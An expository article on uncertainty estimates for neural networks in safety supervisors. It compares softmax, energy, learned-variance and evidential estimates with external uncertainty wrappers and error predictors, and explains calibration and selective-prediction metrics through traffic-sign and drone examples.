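# Uncertainty Estimates for Neural Networks in Safety Supervision: From the Network Itself or From an External Estimator

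## What an uncertainty estimate is for and where it can come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on examples with known answers and adjusting the weights until the outputs mostly match those answers. Networks built this way recognise road signs, sort blood cells and find vehicles in camera images. They also make mistakes, and because no training set covers everything a camera might capture, nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause them. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each output a number for how likely it is to be wrong.

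A safety-critical system needs an uncertainty estimate to decide, case by case, whether to act on the network's output. The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is older than deep learning. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, trace one line of it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for refusing when the true probabilities are known. For a neural network they are not known, so the estimate has to come either from the network itself or from a separate model or rule that evaluates the network. Most of the engineering work on that choice concerns perception in vehicles and aircraft, but the same choice now comes up with language models.

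### A car reads "speed limit 50"

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that recognizes traffic signs, built for a small in-car computer. One network finds sign-like regions in the camera's video, and a second network sorts each region into one of 41 categories. If the second network classifies a region as "speed limit 50", should the car act on it?

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades sign-recognition mistakes by severity. Mistaking a pedestrian-crossing sign for a school-crossing sign poses no safety risk, but reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 may lead to a serious accident. For our car, the dangerous mistake is reading a 30 as a 50.

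The sorting network is the *component*, meaning the network whose outputs the system uses and whose errors somebody has to catch. Its last layer produces one raw number per category, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into scores p:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. With only three categories, and logits of 8 for "50", 5 for "80" and 2 for "30", the scores are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. The system takes the category with the highest score. Logits of 3, 0 and −3 give exactly the same scores, because the scores depend only on the gaps between logits and not on how high or low the logits are overall.

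The 95% score need not equal the chance that the sign really says 50. To measure that chance, one would gather many outputs with scores near 95%, compare them with the real signs, and count how many were correct. Softmax involves no such count. A score that does match the measured frequency is called *calibrated*. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give two reasons not to expect a match. First, networks are trained to give accurate answers rather than calibrated probabilities, although a note in the paper acknowledges that the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes to some extent. Second, the network cannot answer "none of the above". If a postcode reader is shown a bug splattered across the page, its scores for the ten digits must still add up to one.

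Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the second point with a network for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features probably fit "dog" even worse than they fit "cat", so "cat" gets the higher score instead of the 50% each that one might hope for. They also cite a more worrying result by Hein and colleagues, that the top score in a common type of network can keep rising as the input moves further from the training data.

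The error can go in either direction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer errors, and for years the standard complaint was that networks were overconfident. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models more often gave scores that were too low on familiar data. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore won't correct the error.

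### What the supervisor does with an estimate

The part of the system that uses the estimate is the *supervisor*. In the simplest design, it accepts the network's output for input x if the uncertainty u(x) is below a threshold t, and otherwise switches the system to a *fallback*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) gives stopping at the side of the street and handing an image to a person as examples of fallbacks. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a "safe track" without machine learning, which engineers could certify by conventional means.

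Both of these papers count the estimator as part of the supervisor. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) use the word more narrowly, which is more convenient because it separates estimating from acting. Their supervisor receives a value and its uncertainty, and replaces the value with a safe default if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. They also tie the uncertainty to a particular kind of failure. For the car, the relevant uncertainty is whether the speed limit reading is too high, and a cautious default would be the lowest limit that could apply on that road.

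Weiss and Tonella tested a supervisor on photographs of European traffic signs from several sources, many of them of bad quality. The network alone was right on 79% of the test images. They used the highest softmax score as the uncertainty estimate and set the threshold to reject about one in ten correct outputs on validation data. The supervisor accepted 74% of the test images (its *acceptance rate*), and the network was right on 96% of those. Multiplying their rounded figures shows that wrong readings reach the car on about 3% of all images (the *residual hazard*), down from 21% without the supervisor. The supervisor also rejects a correct output on about 8% of all images (the *availability cost*). With a threshold that rejects only one in a hundred correct outputs, the availability cost drops to around 1%, but the residual hazard rises to about 11%.

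Three misread signs in a hundred is still a lot for a car, but the result qualifies the complaints about softmax. A score can be poor as a probability and still be good at separating doubtful outputs from sound ones. This ability is called *discrimination*.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

An output can be doubtful for two different reasons, which Weiss and Tonella illustrate with handwritten digits. One of their images could be a 1 or a 4, and even a perfect network could not tell which the writer intended. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Another image shows a four written as a Roman numeral. A person can read it easily, but a network trained without Roman numerals has no basis for recognizing it. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and training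 on suitable examples would reduce it.

An example of the first kind is a distant road sign so blurred that a 30 looks just like an 80. An example of the second is a sign whose design never appeared in the training pictures. Such a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in operation is called *distribution shift*.

Softmax scores can express the first kind, since a well-trained network can split its score evenly between 1 and 4. They cannot express the second, as Gawlikowski and colleagues point out, which is why the network labels the bird a cat. Ruggieri and Pugnana accordingly distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, which declines inputs close to the boundary between two categories, from *novelty rejection*, which declines inputs far from the training data. Their example of novelty rejection is a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger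 than any in its training set.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the chosen model and the information it gets. The blurred sign stays ambiguous for a network that receives only one video frame, but most of the ambiguity goes away if the system also gets the next twenty frames or a map. The labels are best taken as a hint about the remedy (better inputs for aleatoric uncertainty, better training for epistemic) rather than as a fact about the sign.

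### Three questions about any estimate

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, put our car in three situations. In each, the network outputs "speed limit 50" with a score of, say, 99.99%. A separate estimator called an *uncertainty wrapper* uses the car's GPS position and rain sensor to put an upper bound on the chance of error. In dry weather, inside the area the engineers designed the system for, the bound is 0.2%. In the same place with 7 mm of rain per hour, it is 1.7%. In dry weather with coordinates in New York, outside the intended area, it is 100%. As Groß and colleagues define the term, an uncertainty of 100% means that nothing is known about whether the failure is present, so the reading may still be correct.

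The figures are meant to illustrate the design, but they show how much two estimates for the same output can differ. Even the lowest of the three bounds is twenty times the 0.01% from taking the score at face value.

Authors draw the line between internal and external estimates in different places. Gawlikowski and colleagues divide methods for single networks into internal and external ones. The external methods work on an already trained network and keep the prediction separate from the estimate. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, distinguish "model-intrinsic" from "externalized" estimates, and *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) adds a hybrid category for methods with parts on both sides. It is easier to ask what produces the estimate, what the estimator uses (the input, the output,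 or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network), and whether anyone must change or retrain the component.

| Method | Who produces the estimate | What it reads | Must the component change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | The component, in one pass | Its own output layer | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The component, in many passes with neurons switched off at random | The spread of its own outputs | Not if it already has dropout layers |
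| Deep ensemble | Several networks with separate training | Disagreement among their outputs | Yes, several networks replace one |
| Probe | A small classifier | The component's activations | No, but it needs access to them |
| Error predictor | A second model that learns where the component fails | Usually the input and the output | No |
| Uncertainty wrapper | A decision tree with a statistical bound | Conditions such as rain and location, sometimes the output | No |
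| Input monitor | A model of what the training data looked like | The input | No |

An *in-component estimate* is one that the component itself produces, in one or more passes. An *external estimator* is a separate model or rule that evaluates the component's outputs without changing the component.

An ensemble can provide either an in-component or an external estimate, depending on how the car uses it. If the car acts on the combined answer of all the networks, the ensemble is the component, and the disagreement among its members is an in-component estimate. Adopting an ensemble in this way also changes the answers. In the traffic-sign study by Weiss and Tonella, combining the networks raised the unsupervised accuracy from 79% to 81%. If the car acts on one network's answer and uses the others only to check it, the others are an external estimator that resembles the network it checks.

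Probes are hard to classify for another reason. A probe is external by the definition above, because it is a separate model that engineers train while the component stays frozen, but all its inputs come from inside the component. Engineers therefore cannot use a probe if the supplier sells the network sealed, and they must refit it if the supplier retrains the network, because retraining changes what the probe's inputs mean.

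### The case for each side

The argument for an in-component estimate is that the network's own processing holds information about the particular image. Nearly equal logits for "30" and "50", for example, provide information about that sign at that moment that no rain sensor can supply. Such an estimate also takes little extra computation, since a softmax score needs no further model.

Some recent evidence suggests that simple scores are hard to improve on. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained one image classifier on small photographs in ten categories, froze it, and compared its highest softmax score with an external measure, the distance between the image's activations and the average for the predicted category. When one wrong and one right output were picked at random, the softmax score marked the wrong one as more uncertain about 92% of the time, and the distance did so about 82% of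 the time. Adding the distance to the softmax-based measures made the ranking worse. But the study tested a single network on clean images, with a deliberately crude distance. The distance also used only what the network had already computed, so we can infer little from this result about an estimator with information of its own.

The best argument for an external estimator is that it can use information the network may not receive. Jöckel and colleagues point out that weather, time of day and position can all affect whether an output is right. Their wrapper sorts situations with a decision tree, which a domain expert can read and dispute branch by branch, and gives each branch an error bound at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Its builders can test the wrapper on its own data and revise it without changing the network.

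In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) observe that off-the-shelf networks often come without uncertainty estimates because building them in can hurt predictive performance. Adding them later usually requires access to the network's parameters or gradients, which a buyer may not have. Their method fits a second model to only the inputs and the frozen network's outputs.

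Each estimate can catch problems that the other misses. If a sticker covers part of a 30 sign on a dry day inside the intended area, the softmax score may well drop, but the wrapper's bound stays at 0.2% unless one of its factors registers stickers. In New York, outside that area, the softmax score stays at 99.99%, and only a check of the car's GPS coordinates against a map boundary stops the car from acting on the network's output.

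## How the quality of an estimate is measured

Engineers choosing between a softmax score and an uncertainty wrapper need a way to grade both on the same images. Suppose the sign-reading network misreads 80 of 1,000 labelled images. A supervisor rejects 150 of the images, including 60 that the network misread. The car then acts on 850 readings, of which 20 are wrong, and discards 90 correct readings.

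If the estimator instead ignored the image and always gave "8% chance of error", it would be perfectly calibrated, since 8% of the readings are wrong. It would also be useless to the supervisor, because any threshold would either accept or reject every image. If the supervisor had to reject 150 images, it would have to pick them at random and would catch 12 errors on average instead of 60.

An estimate can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose the estimator gives 90% to each of the 150 rejected images and 20% to each of the other 850. The real error rates in the two groups are 40% and 2.35%, so both values are far too high, but with the threshold at 50% the supervisor rejects the same 150 images as before. Calibration matters when somebody reads the value as a probability, for instance to compare it with a limit on acceptable risk. A supervisor that only compares the value with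 a threshold tuned on data needs discrimination but not calibration.

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the images into bins by their estimated error probability and compares, in each bin, the average estimate with the share of errors:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |w_b − u_b|

Here n is the number of images, n_b the number in bin b, u_b the average estimated error probability of the images in that bin, and w_b the share of them that the network misread. The constant estimate of 8% has an ECE of zero. The estimate with values of 90% and 20% has an ECE of 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.225.

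Binning can hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite deviations within one bin can cancel. If half the images in a bin have an estimated error rate of 2% and a real one of 6%, and the other half have these figures swapped, the estimated and real rates both average 4%. The bin then adds nothing to the ECE, even though the estimator ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

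Chance has the opposite effect and tends to raise the ECE. If a bin holds 25 images with a true error rate of 8%, one expects two errors. Finding none or four gives a gap of 0.08, and because the formula takes absolute values, such gaps never cancel between bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *V-ECE*. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, generated new labels for which they knew the true calibration error, and ran 17 estimators on them. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data, as binned ECE does, were too high in 69 to 98% of the runs. V-ECE instead learns a correction on part of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. Its variants were too high in 13 to 34% of the runs, and on average they err low. The median true calibration error was 0.012, so a reported ECE of 0.01 or 0.02 means little without the number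 of images and bins.

Using more bins to compute the expected calibration error (ECE) reveals local miscalibration but adds noise. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that the overall ECE of clinical classifiers changed moderately with the number of bins, while the calibration error for positive labels stayed well above that for negative labels regardless of the binning. An average over all road signs could likewise hide poor calibration on one rare and important sign.

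*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a result that holds for every possible estimator of the squared version of ECE. If the scores can take any value in some interval around c, there is a data distribution on which the estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average. For c = 0.5, this bound is 0.125, and collecting more images does not lower it. In such distributions, miscalibration jumps up and down between neighbouring scores, which is unusual in practice.

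rankECE measures calibration error without bins. It sorts the images by score, computes each image's deviation (outcome minus score), multiplies the deviations of neighbouring images and averages the products. If the scores are right, positive and negative products balance out. If the scores are too low in some region, neighbouring deviations there tend to share a sign, so their products are positive on average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and with at least four images it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

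### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the estimate u_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the network misread image i and 0 if not:

B = (1/n) Σ_i (u_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, and the score is *proper*, meaning that nobody can improve the expected result by reporting something other than the true probability. If we group the images by the value of their estimate, it splits into three parts:

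B = w(1 − w) − Σ_k (n_k / n)(w_k − w)² + Σ_k (n_k / n)(u_k − w_k)²

The first part, the *variance*, depends only on the network's overall error rate w, and here it is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' error rates w_k spread around w, and it lowers the score. The third, *unreliability*, is a squared calibration error. Berta and colleagues write any proper score as a calibration error plus a remainder, which for the Brier score equals variance minus resolution.

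The constant 8% estimate has no resolution and no unreliability, so it scores 0.0736. An estimator that gives the correct 40% and 2.35% to the two groups gains 0.0181 in resolution and scores 0.0555. If it gives 90% and 20% instead, the resolution is the same, but unreliability adds 0.0640 and the score rises to 0.1195. The Brier score therefore ranks an estimator that flags 60 of 80 errors below one that gives every image the same estimate. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to using the Brier score this way because it mixes calibration into what should be a test of ranking. The Brier score also applies only to probabilities, so a distance measured on the network's activations would need converting first.

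### AUROC

Discrimination has its own measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors that the supervisor catches against the share of correct outputs it rejects, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals a probability:

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right)

where u_wrong and u_right are the estimates for a randomly chosen wrong output and a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 92% and 82% that Gogulapati found for softmax and for the distance measure are values of this kind.

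Our supervisor catches 60 of 80 errors (75%) and rejects 90 of 920 correct readings (9.8%). If its estimator produces only two values, the AUROC is 0.826. A second estimator that places all 80 errors among the 400 most uncertain images, but cannot rank those 400 any further, has the same AUROC. If the car can reject only 150 images, the second estimator misses 50 errors on average, compared with 20 for the first. If the car can reject 400, the second estimator misses none, which the first could guarantee only by rejecting every image. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not show which estimator is better at the threshold the system will use.

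| Estimated error probability | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors accepted when 150 images are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for every image | 0 | 0.074 | 0.50 | 68 on average |
| 40% for 150 images, 2.35% for 850 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.83 | 20 |
| 90% for the same 150 images, 20% for 850 | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.83 | 20 |
| 20% for 400 images, 0% for 600 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.83 | 50 on average |

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If the network misread only 8 images in 1,000 and the supervisor kept the same two rates, it would catch 6 errors and reject about 97 correct readings. Roughly one rejection in 17 would then be justified, compared with two in five before, but the AUROC would be the same. For this reason, Weiss and Tonella prefer *average precision*, which averages the share of justified rejections over the thresholds.

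### The risk-coverage curve

None of the ranking measures takes account of how good the network is in the first place. The *risk-coverage curve* does. For each threshold it plots the error rate among accepted outputs (the selective risk) against the acceptance rate, which this literature calls coverage. With a_i = 1 if the supervisor accepts image i and 0 otherwise:

selective risk = Σ_i y_i a_i / Σ_i a_i

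In the example, the curve shows a risk of 8% at full acceptance and 20/850 = 2.35% at 85% acceptance. Henriksson and colleagues included this curve in their 2019 framework because the other plots left out the supervised network. When they tested a softmax supervisor on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, the risk stayed above zero even as acceptance approached zero, because some of the outputs with the highest scores were wrong.

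Averaging the selective risk over all acceptance rates gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that all work on detecting a classifier's errors should report it. At the time, several research communities pursued that aim with separate tests and rarely compared their methods. Work on unfamiliar inputs, for example, tested whether a method recognized an outlier, regardless of whether the classifier had misclassified it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) still found it necessary to distinguish outliers from errors, because a network may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones.

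Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all these communities on the same benchmark. It covered six image collections, including wildlife camera photos and tissue samples, and several kinds of distribution shift, from blurred or noisy pictures to new categories. None of the published methods they tested beat the simple softmax baselines across the whole range. The highest softmax score, from a single pass or averaged over many passes with dropout, was best or nearly best everywhere except on new categories. Methods designed to spot outliers did best when the new images were very different from the training data, but lost that advantage on subtler shifts.

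A comparison of ConfidNet with averaged softmax shows why the measure should include the network's accuracy. ConfidNet is an added module that learns to predict the probability of the true class. It beat averaged softmax on AUROC in its original publication, and the benchmark reproduced this result. But the dropout passes that averaged softmax averages over also made the classifier more accurate. On AURC, where lower is better, averaged softmax did better on both datasets in question (0.067 against 0.073 on the harder one).

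The benchmark also revealed a rounding problem in the softmax baseline. A very confident network produces softmax scores so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and the tied outputs can't be ranked against each other. For one accurate network, this affected 82% of outputs in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. Earlier papers that reported beating softmax may therefore have compared their methods with a baseline weakened by rounding.

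Two years later, Traub, Jaeger and colleagues found a flaw in AURC. If the single most confident output is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls slowly as less confident outputs are included. With 1,000 images, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. On one collection of small photographs, a method scored better on AURC than another despite being worse in both accuracy and ranking, largely because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

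They propose dividing by all images instead of only the accepted ones. For simple right-or-wrong outcomes this quantity is the residual hazard, and its average over all acceptance rates, AUGRC, has a closed form in terms of accuracy A:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · A(1 − A) + ½(1 − A)²

Our supervisor has an AUGRC of 0.016, compared with 0.003 for a perfect ranking and 0.040 for a random one. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six collections, so the finer placings in the 2022 benchmark depend on the choice of summary measure. AUGRC still averages over thresholds. Its formula contains only accuracy and AUROC, so it cannot separate the two estimators with an AUROC of 0.826 either.

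### The distance from a perfect ranking

The best possible supervisor for a given network would rank its outputs perfectly, rejecting every error before any correct output. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this as the benchmark. If the network has accuracy A, the best possible accuracy on accepted outputs at acceptance rate c is 1 when c is at most A, and A/c above that. They call a supervisor's shortfall from this accuracy the *selective-classification gap*. With A = 0.92 and c = 0.85, a perfect ranking would reject all 80 errors and 70 correct readings, so every accepted reading would be correct. Our supervisor's accepted readings are 97.65% correct, so its gap is 2.35 percentage points.

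Rabanser and Papernot prove that the sum of five terms bounds the gap measured on test data:

- ambiguity in the inputs, which no estimator can resolve (if twenty signs are so blurred that each reading is a coin toss, the supervisor can reject all twenty but cannot pick out the ten wrong ones)
- the limited capacity of the network
- ranking error, where the estimator puts outputs in the wrong order
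- chance variation in a finite test set
- imperfect training and distribution shift

A better estimator most directly reduces the ranking error. Recalibration mostly does not reduce it, because if a correction raises or lowers scores without changing their order, the supervisor still rejects the same images. In tests with three networks on photographs in 100 categories, the most common recalibration method consistently improved ECE but barely changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. The gap widened as the images became more corrupted.

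An engineer cannot use the bound to determine exactly how much of a gap each cause explains, because the terms interact. For example, a larger network often improves both accuracy and ranking. The paper's single-number summary of the gap is an area derived from AURC, and it heavily weights confident errors, which Traub and colleagues criticize.

Rabanser and Papernot offer a practical way to check whether an external estimator could help, which is to train a second model to predict the network's errors. If the second model beats the network's own score, the score's ranking could be improved. Otherwise, the score may already be close to the best available, although a second model with other inputs, such as GPS or a rain sensor, might still do better.

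### Scoring the component and the supervisor together

Weiss and Tonella evaluate the pair at the threshold in use. *Supervised accuracy* is the accuracy on accepted outputs, here 830/850 = 0.976, and they insist on reading it alongside the acceptance rate, here 0.85, because a supervisor can reach high accuracy by accepting almost nothing. The *S-score* combines the two. With supervised accuracy a and acceptance rate c:

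S_β = (1 + β²) · a · c / (β² · a + c)

With β = 1, accuracy and acceptance rate count equally, and the example scores 0.91. Switching the supervisor off gives an accuracy of 0.92, an acceptance rate of 1 and a score of 0.96, so with equal weights, letting all 80 errors through scores higher than using the supervisor. With β = 0.5, which gives accuracy more weight, the score is 0.95 with the supervisor and 0.93 without it. Weiss and Tonella use the score to compare supervisors set to the same false-alarm rate on validation data, which is safer than using it to decide whether to have a supervisor. For that decision, the choice of β must be justified by the application.

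Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure a monitor's benefits and drawbacks separately. In the simplest case, residual hazard and availability cost are the shares calculated earlier for the traffic-sign network, 20/1,000 = 0.020 and 90/1,000 = 0.090. They also measure the *safety gain*, the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, here 60/1,000 = 0.060.

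Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate of 0.080. These counts assume that every accepted error is equally harmful and that rejecting an output is always safe. The first assumption fails for road signs, where some misreadings are more harmful than others, so Guerin and colleagues define the measures more generally by comparing whole systems. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the supervisor than without it, residual hazard is how much less safe the supervised system is than one whose network never errs, and availability cost is how much progress on its task the system loses because of the supervisor.

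A monitor's scores can differ greatly depending on whether they are based on the detector's errors in each frame or on collisions and driving time. In one test, a simulated car braked when a network detected a pedestrian ahead, and a monitor stopped the car when the picture had too little contrast or when detections changed implausibly between frames. Across 53 simulations with various image faults, the monitor looked good when measured frame by frame against the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Measured by collisions and driving time, the safety gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075, and the availability cost was 0.800. The monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80%, because the simulated car never restarted after an alarm and a single false alarm ended the trip.

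Rejecting an output can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that must find an emergency landing spot in a city. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when judged on whether it recognized unsafe spots, but only 0.108 when judged on where the drone would actually come down. If the monitor rejects a good spot and no other is available, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. In such a system, the 90 wrongly rejected outputs in our example would count against safety as well as availability.

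## Estimates from a single pass through the network

The cheapest estimates reuse numbers that the component computes anyway. Weiss and Tonella define three of them from the softmax scores p_1, …, p_K:

- the highest score, max p_k
- the gap between the two highest scores
- the softmax entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

A low highest score, a small gap between the two highest scores, or a high entropy indicates uncertainty. For the "speed limit 50" reading with scores of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, the gap is about 90 percentage points and the entropy is 0.21, out of a maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. Each measure takes a few arithmetic operations and requires no retraining.

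All three measures rank images in the same order when there are only two categories, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose one image has scores of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another has scores of 50%, 25% and 25%. The highest score is the same for both. The gap between the top two scores is zero for the first image and 25 points for the second, so the first is more doubtful by that measure. It is less doubtful by entropy (0.69 against 1.04), because its scores are spread over two categories instead of three.

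In practice the choice among these measures seems to matter little. In the traffic-sign test described earlier, the highest score gave 96% accuracy and the gap gave 97%, both with 74% of inputs accepted. Entropy reached 98% by rejecting more inputs, with 71% accepted.

Weiss and Tonella also tested corrupted images of handwritten digits, on which the network's accuracy was 76%. A supervisor using the highest score raised accuracy on accepted outputs to 96% but accepted only 49% of the images. By their rounded figures, it rejected nearly four in ten correct readings, although its threshold had been set on clean images, of which it rejected one in ten. The score therefore responded to the corruption, and the main drawback was reduced availability.

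### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the *energy score* keeps it:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score is computed from a network's logits, and lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input. Two sets of logits with identical softmax scores can have different energies: logits of 8, 5 and 2 give −8.05, and logits of 3, 0 and −3 give −3.05. According to *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), Liu and colleagues proposed the score in 2020 because softmax can be arbitrarily high on unfamiliar inputs. *VOLTA* reports a test in which a network trained on photographs in ten categories had to tell new photographs of those categories from photographs in 100 other categories. The energy score reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a recalibrated softmax network reached 0.78, with standard deviations of about 0.014 over three training runs, so the gain is small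 and may not be real.

The energy score's weakness is that ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the logits, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax scores. If familiar images get low energy, that is a by-product of training. Liu and colleagues also proposed an extra loss that pushes the energies of familiar and unfamiliar examples apart, but this requires unfamiliar examples for training. Energy also isn't a probability, and it can be worse than softmax at the supervisor's main job. Ray and Srivastava cite Xia and Bouganis's finding that many methods that beat softmax at spotting unfamiliar inputs are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones.

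### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

A simple classifier might have a single input number x, two logits, x and −x, and training examples that all had x between −2 and 2. Its score for the first category is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), which is 88% at x = 1 and within about two parts in a billion of 100% at x = 10, far outside the training data. The energy falls from −1.13 at x = 1 to −10 at x = 10, so the energy also makes the input at x = 10 look more familiar.

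Many image networks behave like this on a larger scale. Their units output either zero or a linear function of their input, so the whole network is piecewise linear. If an input moves far enough in a straight line, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate. The gaps between logits then generally keep widening, and the top score approaches 100%. This explains the result by Hein and colleagues mentioned earlier. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it is computed only on the training examples.

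A camera's pixels have a limited range, so no real image lies infinitely far out. The more practical danger is an unfamiliar sign that shares a few strong features with a known one. Softmax still does moderately well, which Pearce and colleagues, cited by Ray and Srivastava, attribute to how training places the boundaries between categories and to the filtering effect of a deep network's layers.

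How well softmax does depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran many uncertainty methods on the same image classifier and found a plain single network "highly competitive" at deciding which outputs to reject. But ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network at recognising images from an obviously different source, such as close-ups of textures.

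### Learning a variance

Softmax scores don't exist for regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A network can instead produce two outputs for each image, a mean μ and a variance σ². Engineers then train it as if the true distance y came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance:

p(y | x) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

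Training should make the observed distances as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of this density. Without the constant ½ ln 2π, this *Gaussian negative log-likelihood* is

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term shrinks as the variance grows, and the first term charges for that growth. Here is the loss for two sizes of error, each with a small and a large standard deviation σ:

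| Error y − μ | Loss with σ = 1 m | Loss with σ = 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0 + 8 = 8.00 | 1.39 + 0.50 = 1.89 |
| 0.5 m | 0 + 0.125 = 0.13 | 1.39 + 0.01 = 1.39 |

The large variance cuts the loss by three quarters when the network is 4 m off, but makes it about eleven times as high when the network is 0.5 m off. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives large variances to the kinds of image on which it tends to be far off, so nobody has to label images as uncertain. For a group of images with the same variance, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives the group's mean squared error as the best value.

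The method costs one more output per predicted quantity, plus retraining. One aircraft landing system uses variances learned in this way.

Its failures also follow from the formula. The variance reflects errors on the training images, so it comes out too small if the network has nearly memorised them. Suppose errors have shrunk to 0.2 m in training but are typically 1 m on new images. The network then outputs a σ near 0.2 m, and a typical error is five times that. The variance is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. On unfamiliar images, the network extrapolates it just as it does the mean, so it need not rise.

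The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted mean μ is (μ − y)/σ², so a 4 m error produces a gradient of magnitude 4 if σ is 1 m, but only 0.25 if σ is 4 m. Once the network has assigned a large variance to a difficult kind of image, training does less to improve its predictions for those images.

### Evidential networks

*Evidential* networks are also designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs the parameters α_1, …, α_K of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over all possible sets of category probabilities, rather than a single set. The average probability for category k is α_k / S, where S is the sum of the parameters. The larger S is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

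Consider again the network for cats and dogs. A picture that could equally well show either animal should get parameters like (50, 50): the network has good grounds for a 50–50 split. A bird should get (1, 1), which makes every split equally plausible. A softmax layer would have to give 50% and 50% in both cases. The usual measure of the difference is the *mutual information*, the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy:

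I = H(average π) − average of H(π)

Here π is a set of category probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The subtracted term serves as the aleatoric part, and the remainder I serves as the epistemic part. I is 0.193 for Dirichlet parameters (1, 1) and 0.005 for (50, 50).

The difficulty lies in training a network to produce such numbers. The training data contain the answers "cat" and "dog", but no example shows how uncertain the network ought to be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, make the problem plain with a coin. Let π be the probability of heads and y the result of a toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If the loss is the squared error averaged over the network's distribution for π, then

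average of (π − y)² = (average π − y)² + variance of π

Reducing the variance to zero lowers the loss, whatever the data. The learner therefore minimizes its loss by reporting complete certainty about the coin, whether the data contain ten tosses or a million.

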